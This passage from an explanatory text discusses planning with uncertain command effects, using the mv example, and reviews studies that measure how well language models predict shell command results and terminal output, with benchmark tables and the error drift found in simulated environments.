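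Robertson tested DeFAULT on five families of planning problems, none of which involved files. DeFAULT found better plans than a planner that ignored the doubtful effects, at a similar speed. Counting diagnoses scaled better than counting versions.

Plans 2 and 3 tie in the table, but plan 3 would do more damage if it failed. The real mv replaces a file of the same name, changes the directory's date and, within one file system, keeps the moved file's date. This behavior matches row "O, D", in which plan 2 works and plan 3 destroys the older paper. If plan 2 failed, the user would only have a draft with the wrong date. Counting versions gives the two failures equal weight, and it gives every version equal weight, however unlikely the writer thinks it is.

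An experiment would break the tie. Robertson distinguishes a doubtful effect from a random one, because a doubtful effect happens either every time or never. The softbot could therefore move one scrap file onto another before planning. Once it saw that O is real, only the last four rows would remain. Plan 2 would work in two of those four versions, plan 3 in none, and plan 4 in all.

The experiment settles the question only as far as mv behaves consistently, and mv works differently when it moves a file to another file system than when it moves one within the same file system. DeFAULT also depends on someone having thought of O, D and M. If nobody had suspected that mv could replace a file, the table would have four rows, and plan 3 would work in all of them. Garland and Lesh's method does not need these possibilities listed in advance because it treats every unchecked effect as a risk, so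 it also reports many more risks.

### Asking a language model what a command will do

A language model can predict a command's result without an operator. Three studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how well this works.

Ragsdale and Boppana (2025), in *ShIOEnv*, collected 357 command lines that people had typed into honeypots, which are decoy computers for watching attackers. They ran each one in a small virtual machine and recorded the printed output, exit status and changes to files and settings. They then gave each language model the command line and a description of the machine, and asked it to predict the same information.

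| Predictor | Exactly right | Overlap of predicted and real changes to the system |
|---|---|---|
| Cowrie, a honeypot program with handwritten rules | 16.5% | 0.248 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 17.1% | 0.164 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 24.7% | 0.570 |
| a small model trained on 500,000 recorded runs | 45.7% | 0.578 |

Before scoring, Ragsdale and Boppana replaced numbers with markers, so a prediction with the wrong word count could still be scored as exactly right. Their best method for choosing training examples used a grammar for each command, taken from its manual, to generate valid arguments. A model trained on 100,000 of these examples did better than one trained on 500,000 with random arguments, many of which only produced error messages. Dropping examples in which most of the arguments made no difference raised the best exact score to 48.2%.

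The two general-purpose models in that study were small. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) tested larger models on sessions recorded while AI agents worked on real tasks. In the terminal part of the test, each model received the session so far and the next command, and predicted what would appear on the screen. Another language model compared the prediction with the real screen and marked it for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and completeness. The researchers combined these marks into a score from 0 to 100, so a score of 60 does not mean that 60% of the predictions were right.

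*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests Trace2Env on the same 354 terminal predictions. Trace2Env gives the model a reference book made from 20 recorded sessions and keeps a running list of what is true in the current session.

| Model | Method | Terminal score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | prompt only | 53.69 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | prompt only | 55.76 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, larger version | trained to predict such results | 57.73 |
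| Claude Opus 4.8 | prompt only | 59.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | prompt only | 60.65 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-flash | Trace2Env | 64.12 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | Trace2Env | 65.42 |

The Qwen Team also wrote programs to check specific points, such as whether a file the agent wrote earlier has the right contents when read later, or whether an invalid command produces an error. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest on the terminal checks, at 68.6%. Across all kinds of task, factual accuracy was the weakest of the five qualities.

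These models can predict some things that no softbot operator could express. A UWL planner has to run `wc` to learn its counts. In one recorded session, the Qwen model correctly predicted that `wc -c` would print 53 by counting the characters in file text it had seen earlier. Training a model to predict command results also improved it as an agent. The predictions it made in its reasoning were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%, and it completed 39.55% of the tasks in a standard terminal test, up from 33.25%.

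Commands that print nothing are harder to track. In Long and colleagues' example, an agent deletes report.txt and sees no message, but a later attempt to read the file has to fail. Trace2Env therefore has the model produce both the screen text and any changes to the running list of facts after each command. Another part of the system checks the changes before storing them. A fact missing from the list counts as unknown, as in UWL and XII.

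To see how errors build up over many steps, Long and colleagues had an agent carry out household tasks in a text game simulated by a language model, then replayed its commands in the real game. With a simple prompt, the agent succeeded in 97% of the simulated tasks, but only 3% of those command sequences worked in the real game. In one case the agent typed a command that the game does not support, but the model's response showed it working, and later responses were consistent with that error. With Trace2Env, the agent succeeded in 88% of the simulated tasks and 85% of the replays. When it played the real game from the start, it succeeded in 93% of the tasks.

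Rules written in advance contributed little to these gains. On the terminal test, Long and colleagues began with a bare list of actions and kinds of fact. Adding general rules, similar to operators, that a language model had drawn from the recorded sessions changed the score by −1.12 (standard error 0.90). Adding examples from the sessions, similar to Caruca's records of real runs, raised it by 2.45 (standard error 0.89).

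*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of such predictors, notes that when the description is written as code or planning operators, people can inspect it, replay it and verify it separately from the language model that wrote it. Someone who reads an mv operator can notice that it omits the overwriting of a file already at the destination, and can add it. A model that predicts each result afresh may predict the overwrite one time and miss it the next, with no line that someone could correct.
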